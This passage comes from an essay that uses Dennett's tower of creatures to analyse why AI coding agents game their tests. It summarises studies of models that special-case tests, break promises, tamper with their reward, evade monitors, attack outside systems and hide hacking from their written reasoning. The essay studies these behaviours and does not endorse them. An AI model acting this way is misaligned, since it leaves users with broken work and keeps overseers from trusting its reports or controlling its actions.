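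The summary fails when the route changes. Suppose the blue command opens room 1, which holds the blue token, and the amber command opens room 2, which holds the amber token. With blue now worth 1 and amber 0, the experimenter places the agent directly in each room and lets it find that the tokens have been swapped. A planner can work out that the amber command now leads to the blue token. An agent with only the stored summary will keep using the blue command, because it hasn't used either command since the swap.

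The way the experimenter devalues the token can also make the results misleading. Training the agent to refuse blue tokens may directly weaken anything associated with blue, including the command. The experimenter can avoid this by leaving the weights alone and telling the agent that blue tokens are now worthless. The message mustn't mention the commands, or the agent could follow it as an instruction without remembering what either command does.

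Some existing studies come close to such a test. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent that could press a lever, which gave a reward of 1 half the time, or take leisure, which gave a reward of 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards and the average reward for leisure rose to 0.6. The researchers measured how often the agent still pressed the lever after another 750 trials. This is a fair way to study how overtraining makes a habit harder to lose, but the agent received rewards throughout those 750 trials, so giving up the lever wouldn't show foresight.

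*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that managed investments and had their goal changed partway through, for example between making profits and reducing emissions. At the end, some of them described their goal as a mixture of the two. An old goal that persists looks like a habit. But the agent may be repeating its earlier decisions because they are still in its context, which Kwon and colleagues found models tend to do. To tell whether it is a habit, one would have to restart the agent under the new goal without those decisions in its context.

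Schulz and Scheuber also describe their own preprint, in which they trained pairs of identical small language models that performed the same actions and got the same number of rewards. In each pair, only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster than the other in all sixteen pairs. The result suggests that a language model's weights can reflect whether its actions affect its rewards, even when no text says so, but the experiment didn't test whether the model foresees outcomes.

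Schulz and Scheuber recommend testing a *told copy*, a model that reads the whole training history but goes through none of the training, to check whether a description would have been enough to produce the same behavior. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment can't show that training did anything a description wouldn't. They also suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. They tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4 had seemed anxious after reading about traumatic events. Three such models predicted both the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score and the fall after a relaxation text, so the study couldn't distinguish an anxious state from a likely continuation of the story.

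Other models could probably also predict that an agent will stop fetching tokens it knows to be worthless. For an agent that keeps fetching them, Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely most on an experiment that silences the pathway inside the network leading straight from the cue to the response. If habit was overriding a working plan, the agent should then stop fetching blue tokens. The text in front of it hasn't changed, so a likely continuation of that text can't explain the difference. The experiment requires a network in which researchers can tell the habit apart from the plan, which may not be possible in an ordinary language model.

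## Which rung explains a model that games its score

Fetching worthless tokens is an artificial task, but coding agents already pursue a proxy in ordinary work. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that counts the working days between two dates, and supplies three tests. The agent writes a function that recognises the three pairs of dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. It passes every test but doesn't work for any other dates.

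Special-casing the tests could be a habit. Reward may have strengthened it during training, so that the agent now does it whenever it sees a test file. Or the agent may have learned it during this task, because two honest attempts failed and a third, which special-cased one of the tests, scored better.

The agent may also have planned the trick by predicting what the scorer would check and picking the easiest program that would satisfy it. That makes sense only if the agent judges outcomes by the reward signal rather than by whether the program works. Or it may have borrowed the trick from programmers' discussions in its training text or from another agent's code.

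These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes something:

| Source of the trick | Rung | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | Skinnerian in training, fixed after release | Leave the test file in place, but say that the score no longer counts | The agent still special-cases the tests |
| Feedback during the task | Skinnerian, within one conversation | Start a new conversation and withhold scores | The agent goes back to honest attempts |
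| Plan based on a model of the scorer | Popperian | Block the trick, then say that the score no longer counts | The agent finds another way to pass, then stops trying to |
| Text or other agents | Gregorian | Train a copy without the text, or remove the other agent's code | The agent seldom uses the trick |

Removing the tests is a weak way to tell whether an agent special-cases them out of habit or as part of a plan to pass. A test file can trigger the habit, and the plan depends on there being tests to pass, so either kind of agent may stop special-casing when it sees none. The experimenter should therefore leave the file in view and change only whether passing matters.

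Several of these explanations can be true at once, since a model's pretraining data may describe a trick that later training rewards the model for using.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to recognise in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written task. In one case, a function had to return 3 to pass the test, although the correct answer was 2. They told the agents to follow the written task and to stop if they found a flawed test, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. With one altered test per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks taken from real software repairs, but only 2.9 per cent of those from programming contests.

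Feedback during the task explains little of the cheating. The average cheating rate across models rose from 33 to 38 per cent when agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Even this increase may not come from learning, because each extra submission is another chance to cheat.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but this doesn't show that the agents had stopped trying to pass. An agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test that it can't see.

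Making the tests read-only is closer to the blocking experiment in the table. It worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used more methods. They also wrote special cases for particular inputs, changed what "equal" meant in the program, or counted calls so they could give different answers to the same question. A model that relies mostly on one trick seems more driven by habit than one that switches when the trick fails, although the first model might just be worse at finding alternatives.

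### Forbidding the trick

In the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions, and 1 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to stop, explain the flaw and not alter the code just to pass the tests. A completely fixed response would not have changed so much. But o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the same strict prompt, and in the software repairs a stricter prompt only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent.

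METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less encouraging account of o3. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see the whole scoring function. When asked to write a fast program, o3 instead found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

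On one task METR tried five prompts, with 20 runs of each, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

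The difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. This result fits a habit, but it also fits a planner that pursues the score regardless of the instructions.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. The ten "no" answers rule out simple misunderstanding as an explanation for that plan, at least if o3 understood this before it was asked. They don't establish that o3 weighed the user's wishes and overrode them, because it could have acted from habit, as people do when they bite their nails despite knowing they shouldn't.

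A different task comes closer to showing a habit. The agent often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers to some programming problems, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because earlier hacking in training might have instilled it. The behavior resembles a jewel beetle landing on a bottle, but a planner that mistakenly believed the files held the answers would do the same thing. Showing the agent that the files contain no answers would distinguish the two explanations, since only a habit should continue after the correction.

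Newer models respond unevenly to prohibitions. *Reward Hacking*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic system card, gives Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent normally and 20 per cent with a prompt against hacking. For Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt lowered the rate on those problems from 45 to 37.5 per cent, but the rate on impossible computer-use tasks was higher with the prompt than without it.

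### Changing what the model believes about its scorer

A model told that its score no longer counts may not believe it, or may treat the message as a test of its honesty and behave accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* avoids these problems by changing the model's beliefs through further training.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The conflict between the grader and the leadership also mattered, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that its users want it too.

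Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a programming task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
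| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both columns. The late model's conduct depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, so at least part of its promise-breaking was more like a plan. (A flexible rule such as "do what the grader likes" would produce the same result.)

The same method can test whether a model trained to hack has learned only a narrow trick. The researchers applied it to two models that others had trained to hack, using a harmless choice between two code styles. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning only to skip difficult tests would not explain this increase. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so much of that model's hacking may have been habit.

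### Borrowed tricks

Researchers can test whether a model learned its behavior from text by varying the text it trains on. In a 2025 Anthropic report, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as either always or never hacking its rewards. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it.

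A small Claude model hacked in 4.1 per cent of test cases before this training, 7.2 per cent after training on documents that described Claude as always hacking, and 2.9 per cent after training on documents that described it as never hacking. Attempts at a much cruder hack, overwriting the function that marks the answers, remained very rare, rising from 0.02 per cent of cases without any documents to 0.09 per cent after the documents that described Claude as a hacker.

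Realistic later training removed the increase in overwriting and nearly all the increase in deception, though smaller effects on flattery and milder hacks sometimes survived. In another experiment, models that showed little sign of reward-seeking were trained in an environment that rewarded hacks. Those previously trained on documents describing Claude as a hacker reasoned about reward considerably more often than the others. Text can therefore make a model more ready to learn something from reward, even when its behaviour looks normal. But the researchers called the work preliminary, and they used between 92 and 150 million tokens of documents, an unnaturally large quantity.

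Those documents gave the model a reputation to match. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead gave models methods, by training them on documents about ways to fool a testing program, and then rewarded them for passing tests. All four models learned to hack. Two of them were then teamed with models that had not had this training. These models saw their teammates' code for other tasks before writing their own.

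After seeing three such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5 per cent of its own submissions, and after ten, in 84.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 per cent throughout. It could surely have copied the trick, so seeing a method isn't enough to make a model use it. The hack spread from teammates that had both picked up the method from the documents, a cultural source, and learned through reward to use it. Teammates that had only read the documents, or had only practised for reward, passed on almost nothing.

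In some chains of agents, each learning from the one before, the hack survived after the original teammate had left. In one chain, the hack became more common and the justifications in the code became more persuasive. No agent in the chain had to understand the scorer to pass on the hack.

Agents also copy whole answers. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software repairs. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved solution may work, but it is little evidence that the agent could have written it.

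### What spreads from hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a habit of editing test files spread to other behavior, although such a habit should stay with test files. According to Rogero, learning to hack greatly increased other bad conduct, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this conduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

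In a later Anthropic experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew could be hacked. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

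Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved where it had no clear grader, or where no misbehaviour would have scored well, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. They concluded that it seeks reward within the current task. This is plausible because long sequences of suitable actions in unfamiliar situations are hard to explain as one practised trick. Its good behaviour without a grader is weaker evidence, because removing the grader also removes anything that might trigger a habit.

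### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) ran into this problem in practice when it tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained an expected answer.

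Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on four. If the cheats count as failures, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time and its horizon is below eight hours. If they count as successes, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and its horizon is above eight hours. If METR excludes them, the model succeeds on half of the remaining six attempts and its horizon is exactly eight hours.

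For Sol, the choice changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts that cheated left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

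The best estimate of Sol's real ability depends partly on why it cheated. If it cheated only when stuck, counting the cheats as failures is about right. If it cheated out of habit, it may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, and 11.3 hours is too low. The evidence from other models is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, but on another benchmark, cited by Rogero, models that didn't cheat on standard tasks could start cheating on harder ones.

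The three figures don't show whether Sol cheated deliberately. METR counts exploiting bugs and using forbidden strategies as cheating whatever the reason, so an attempt copied from training text counts the same as one planned in detail. METR's other evidence includes a good deal of observed reasoning about the evaluation, and OpenAI's reports of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence makes sense only if somebody might look for it, so this suggests the model had an observer in mind, although training that penalised visible misconduct could also produce concealment as a habit.

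When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed mainly interested in how their scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Written reasoning as evidence

Most recent models write out reasoning before they act, and the cause of score gaming is sometimes found in that reasoning. In 2025 METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it contained discussion of the hacks similar to that in o3's final answers.

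Complicated hacks are the easiest to catch this way because the model has to work out the steps somewhere. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice. A practised trick may not need to be worked out, so we would expect reasoning that never mentions the hack from a model acting out of habit as well as from one that conceals its plans.

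Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found many such omissions. In two of their four models, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30 per cent of hacks, and in the other two nearly all of them, though nobody had trained the models to conceal anything. When asked, one model could identify the methods as reward hacks. But it described its own use of them as a way to *prevent* reward hacking, so its written reason was not a reliable account of why it acted.

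The opposite error is also possible, because a model can discuss the grader at length and then act for another reason. The study of o3's beliefs found talk of graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. To check, an experimenter could rewrite the reasoning, as with Astra's game notes, and see whether the action changes.

Researchers can also study a model's internal states instead of its text. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for hacking in the states a coding agent computes as it writes. The study of o3's beliefs cites a stronger kind of evidence from Anthropic, which found a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is good evidence that thoughts about the grader, written out or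 not, helped produce the score.

### Repairs for each cause

If hacking is a habit, the natural repair is to stop rewarding it, either by fixing the faulty scorer or by dropping the environment from training. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to do both, after its pre-release audits failed to show how badly its models might behave. Rogero notes general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce hacking. Hacker-Opus supports this, since its unauthorised attacks appeared only after training in hackable environments. But repairing a scorer after the model's release leaves the habit in its frozen weights, and METR's attempts with o3 suggest that instructions alone may not override it.

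METR advised developers who catch a model hacking its score to fix the scoring code rather than punish the model. Punishing the hacks a monitor catches also reinforces the ones it misses. Rogero cites evidence that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning and kept hacking.

A developer can reduce exploits learned during a task by limiting the number of attempts or giving the model an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help when they thought a task was impossible. On contradictory repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating changed much less. GPT-5's 45-point drop is far larger than the few points that repeated feedback had added, so it probably committed many of its hacks because it had no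 acceptable way to fail.

Score gaming that comes from planning is the hardest kind to repair. If developers block one exploit, a planner may look for another. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after developers had blocked their route to published answers. More training tasks may not help either, because a planner that predicts the grader correctly still earns full reward. The repair has to change what the planner values, and nobody has shown a reliable way to do that.

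*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit the damage. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, so a model that earns reward through a hack has followed an instruction instead of defying one. Rogero calls it one of the more successful measures against the spread of other misconduct, but adds that how it works is poorly understood and that it has known gaps.

If a model's method of gaming its score is borrowed, developers can change the text or inspect what agents pass to one another. Documents that described Claude as honest lowered hacking only from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent in the small Claude model. Monitors that read transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on Zhong and colleagues' contest problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software repairs, partly because they accepted plausible excuses such as compatibility with older code. Hu, Ghahremani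 and colleagues had either the coding agent or a separate agent review the code. Both kinds of review reduced the number of hacks that got through, though the separate reviewers also rejected some working programs.

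## Whether trained AI systems occupy one rung, several or none

We can explain why a coding agent gamed one test without knowing which of Dennett's four kinds of creature it is. Philosophers and AI researchers have mostly asked a related question, whether such systems are agents at all. The systems' places on Dennett's tower are inferred from these arguments. Depending on the argument, the systems occupy one rung, several or none.

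### What Dennett said about AI

Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, warned that people were handing control of their affairs to "artificial agents that can't think", such as satellite navigation and medical diagnosis systems like IBM's Watson. He worried that people would credit such machines with understanding they didn't have, and then give "basically clueless machines" authority beyond their competence. He didn't object to using them, and thought doctors would be morally obliged to use Watson if it turned out to diagnose better than human experts.

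*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Dennett defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". Competence without comprehension doesn't meet that standard. An intelligent agent has many methods, notices when one fails, and chooses another. Dennett advised against building AI systems with this ability, because agents of almost any kind have reasons to deceive others and protect their own independence. He wanted AI to generate candidate solutions and people to evaluate them.

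This advice divides generate-and-test between a machine and a person. A chemist who gets a thousand candidate molecules from a program and tests the best ten is a Gregorian creature with a good tool. The program only generates candidates, so it has no obvious place on the tower. A coding agent that writes a repair, runs the tests and tries again does both the generating and the testing.

Dennett didn't assign AI to a rung in either case. A clueless machine can still belong on the tower, because the lower rungs require no understanding and include creatures as clueless as the jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle. Dennett could therefore have said without contradiction that a machine can't think and that it is Skinnerian.

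### A single rung

The simplest answer puts a released language model with the beetle, because failure no longer changes its weights.

One objection to calling a model with frozen weights Darwinian is that the model adjusts to what it reads in a conversation much more flexibly than a beetle adjusts to anything. A defender can reply that these adjustments disappear when the conversation ends. A worse problem is that the label hides where a behaviour came from. Suppose one model learned to flatter from its pretraining text and another learned to flatter because people rewarded it. Both are frozen, so both would count as Darwinian, but their developers would have to change different things to prevent flattery in future models.

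The other single-rung answer is that systems trained mainly by reward are Skinnerian. Its best support comes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), which compares two programs. AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It got the correct label after each photograph, and its answer didn't affect which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the changes in its score. Nobody gave it the correct move, and each move affected what it saw next.

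DQN's learning rule extends the one for the rat and the lever by adding the value of the situation that an action leads to:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All values start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first time the player opens the door, the door's value stays at 0, and taking the treasure raises the treasure's value to 5. The second time, the door's value rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. That is more than the coin can be worth, so the player prefers the door because of where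 it leads. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value* and thinks it makes DQN an agent. AlexNet isn't an agent, because its training didn't require it to learn what its answers would lead to.

He also thinks DQN remains an agent when engineers freeze it, since its moves still result from the right kind of learning. Someone might object that a Skinnerian creature has to be able to go on learning. A pigeon that lost the ability to learn after months of pecking a key for grain would still peck because pecking had produced grain, and any explanation of its behaviour would have to mention that. But if the key stopped delivering grain, the pigeon couldn't learn to stop pecking. Like this pigeon, a frozen model trained by reward acquired its behaviour as a Skinnerian creature does but is no more able to correct a mistake than a merely Darwinian one.

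Butlin's definition of an agent doesn't exactly match Dennett's rungs. A system that only learns which of several levers gives the most reward fits Dennett's description of a Skinnerian creature well, but Butlin doesn't generally count it as an agent, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next. Butlin also excludes programs that plan with a model supplied by a programmer and learn nothing, whereas Winfield and Blackmore class very similar robots as Popperian.

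Language models fit the Skinnerian rung less well than DQN does, because so much of their training is prediction. In 2022 Butlin denied that a model with only this training was an agent. During pretraining, the model's prediction doesn't affect which word comes next, so the model can't learn to choose a word for its effect on what follows. He would say the same of a network trained to copy all of DQN's moves, even if the two played identically. Their play could diverge if the game changed and each went on learning in its own way, since DQN could discover better moves from its score and the copy would need somebody to show it.

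### Several rungs

By 2024 Butlin was considering *language agents*, in which software around a language model stores memories, repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out its answers. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises his verdicts on four kinds of system:

| System | What it has | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot | A pretrained language model | Borderline, depending on how systematically it learns within a conversation |
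| Chatbot trained on human feedback | Reinforcement learning as well | Yes, though training dealt with single prompts and not whole conversations |
| Generative agents | Memory, reflection and a list of goals | Yes |
| Reflexion | Evaluation of its own attempts | Clearly yes |

The generative agents were 25 characters in a simulated town. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, collected their suggestions and coordinated the event.

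On the tower, a chatbot trained on human feedback has a Skinnerian history even though its weights no longer change. Reflexion can still learn from its attempts after release because it stores what it learns as text. Adding a search through possible actions makes a system partly Popperian. Butlin (2023) argued that reinforcement learners that use a model to search ahead can act for reasons.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a pure language model is a poor candidate for a mind because it blends the writing of millions of people with different views and lacks lasting memories, stable goals, an imagination in which to try things out, and bodily feelings. But he thinks that, as part of a larger system, it could do what inner speech does for a person.

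Buckner takes this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Young children talk themselves through difficult tasks such as tying their shoes. Later they mutter, and eventually the speech becomes silent. Vygotsky thought this silent speech still helped them plan and keep their attention on a goal. Some experimental evidence supports this. Adults who have to keep repeating irrelevant sentences get worse at finding their bearings when they must combine the shape of a space with other clues.

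Google's *Inner Monologue* robot works similarly. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model uses both to write the next step. When the researchers gave the robot a block too heavy to lift and a hint about why the lift had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter one. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a program has a language model write several partial solutions, judge which are promising and continue from those. Buckner reports that it solved 74 per cent of problems in the Game of 24, compared with 7.3 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Some of that gain may come from the larger number of attempts. Still, the system generates and tests candidates in words before it gives an answer, which is close to what Dennett had in mind for the top of his tower.

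In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) object that language agents inherit the faults of the models inside them, such as making things up and yielding to manipulation, and that memory and tools don't fix these faults. They warn against treating such systems as normal agents with coherent goals. This is good advice for anyone deploying one, but a system that often loses track of its plan is still a planner, though a bad one, so unreliability doesn't disqualify it from a rung. The instability does make it harder to attribute a proxy to the system. If the goal is a line in a text file, someone can replace that line and the same model will pursue the new goal just as readily.

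Rats did not design their own brains, so the system in *Tree of Thoughts* should not be denied credit for its search just because programmers designed it, as a follower of Dennett's 1975 essay might argue. Explaining why a system pursues a proxy requires knowing that it scores candidates before acting and what does the scoring. Here a language model scores them, so any bias in its judgement will steer the search towards answers that fit the bias.

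### No rung at all

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, more like print, markets or bureaucracies than like intelligent agents. They let people use information that others have gathered. Carrigan's *The proto-agency of LLMs* (2024) quotes an earlier essay in which Farrell described art made by language models as "a by-product of collective agency, without itself being an agent".

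If this is right, a model has no rung of its own, just as a pair of scissors has none. The Gregorian creature is the person who uses it. The comparison works well for a model that summarises a report on request. It works less well for the agents that broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that markets crash without anyone intending it, and nobody concludes that a market is a creature. That is fair, but a market crash doesn't involve a single system that writes a plan, meets an obstacle and revises the plan. Carrigan accepts that language models are by-products of collective agency, but thinks one could argue that they have some agency of their own under certain conditions.

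Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, that an animal acts, sees what happens and learns from it, whereas a language model learns from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". A summary of the interview, *Richard Sutton Father of RL Thinks LLMs Are a Dead End*, quotes him as calling a goal "the essence of intelligence". The same year Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called language models "ghosts" rather than animals, because developers train them to imitate human writing instead of creating them through anything like evolution.

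In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel replied that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning. He called it "just short horizon RL", in which, as the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript has it, "the episode is a token long". The gradients show how far this is true. For a right token of probability p and a reward of 1, the average reinforcement gradient is p × (1 − p), against 1 − p for supervised training. The two become equal if the reward is 1/p:

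p × (1 − p) × (1/p) = 1 − p

Patel's formula expresses imitation as reinforcement with very large rewards for unlikely successes. If the right token has a probability of 0.001, a model learning by trial would need about a thousand attempts to get its reward of 1,000, while a model learning by imitation is given the right token every time. The average is the same, but the formula doesn't make a pretrained model Skinnerian, because it doesn't have to try anything to learn.

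His other point, that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts which reward can then improve, is stronger. Developers now routinely train models this way, so Sutton's description fits pretraining better than a finished coding agent. Sutton rejected the idea that imitation was a good basis for learning from experience. Later, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models were roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has also co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning.

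The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), would put trained AI systems on none of the rungs. An organism continually makes and repairs its own parts, and its basic goal is to keep doing so. Nobody else set that goal, so a bacterium swimming towards food, for example, acts on its own behalf. Jaeger argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, so it can imitate agency but never have it.

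The kitchen agents that Buckner describes seem to be a counterexample. Cédric Colas and his colleagues built them to invent their own cooking goals in a text-based world and learn to achieve them. Jaeger could reply that Colas told them to invent goals, but by that reasoning no machine could ever count as setting a goal, because somebody built it.

His claim about self-maintenance is more useful. A beetle that mates with a bottle leaves fewer offspring, but a model that games its tests loses nothing unless its developers notice. The harm falls on whoever wanted a working program. This counts against calling a model Darwinian, since that rung depends on survival and reproduction, but it doesn't show that a machine can't learn from reward or test actions in a simulator. Dennett was impatient with most arguments of this type, but he took seriously a version by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon.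 Deacon thinks that designers who put off the problems of energy and self-repair will end up with the wrong design for a mind.

### Culture before reward

Language models learn in an unusual order. A child is born with reinforcers, learns from pleasure and pain, and only later learns the words for them. A language model learns the words first, because it is trained on many descriptions of rewards, cravings and cheating before any reward changes its weights.

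Whether a trained system has language affects how it can go wrong. If DQN learned to exploit a fault in a game's scoring, telling it that the score no longer counted would make no difference, because it has no language. When researchers gave versions of o3 new documents about what its grader would reward, its behaviour changed, and the change was larger in versions from late in reinforcement training than in early ones. Reward had apparently worked on concepts that the model already had from text. This reverses the order found in animals, which have wants before culture names them, because a language model learns descriptions of ways of acting from culture before reward selects among them.

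The reversal is only partial, because the people who wrote the text had inherited reflexes, learned from rewards and planned before they wrote any of it. The usual order therefore holds for the culture as a whole, but the model learns from the text without first going through those stages. It can describe the taste of sugar without having a reward signal that sugar triggers, and it may have to build an inner model of the world from sentences written for readers who already had one. Buckner's proposal would partly restore the animal order, because he treats the language model as a late addition to a system with its own perception, memory and imagination.

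An experimenter could test whether the order of training matters by training one network on text and then a game, and an identical network on the game and then text. The second stage would include some material from the first to prevent the kind of forgetting seen in DQN, which loses its ability to play one game when engineers train it on another. The experimenter would then tell both networks in writing that the game's scoring had changed. If only the network that learned language first adjusted its play, the order of training would have made a lasting difference. If both adjusted, having both kinds of learning would be enough, regardless of order.

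### Are words enough for the top rung?

A language model works almost entirely with words borrowed from humans, so it might seem to belong on the Gregorian rung even if it doesn't qualify for the lower ones.

Winfield and Blackmore would disagree, since they require a Gregorian robot to have an internal model. Dennett's account suggests the same requirement, because he treated Gregorian creatures as Popperian ones with better tools. If a system can't test options internally, words have no such ability to improve. But Dennett also thought that creatures could begin using words before understanding them, which allows for a speaker with very little thought behind its words.

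Suppose an agent finds a bread recipe that calls for 200 grams of salt instead of 20. A system that only continues text may copy the figure into its shopping list. A system that uses the recipe to imagine the loaf should notice that it would be too salty to eat. Both systems use borrowed words, but only the second can catch a borrowed mistake before acting on it. The stricter standard, which only the second system meets, is therefore better for studying proxies, because a creature that only repeats its culture's methods will also repeat its culture's faulty measures.

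*Tree of Thoughts* meets the stricter standard, at least for number puzzles. A bare language model meets it only if it compares possible continuations internally, and there is still little evidence that it does. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly argue that language models are not yet agents but might become agents with additional modules.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

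Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the systems worked, mainly because people define "agent" differently. For Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025), an agent is a system that can steer outcomes towards a goal. Butlin also requires the system to have learned what its actions lead to, and Jaeger requires a body that makes itself. A robot with a programmed planner could therefore be an agent by the first definition but not by the other two.

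The word "intelligence" causes similar confusion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that the two men talked past each other for much of the interview because Patel was thinking of science and engineering, while Sutton was thinking of human infants.

| Answer | Criterion | What is in dispute as a matter of fact | What is in dispute as a matter of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Experience leaves no lasting change | Whether anything carries over between sessions | Whether adjusting within a conversation is learning |
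| Skinnerian | Reward installed the behaviour | How much came from reward and how much from text | Whether a creature that has stopped learning keeps the label |
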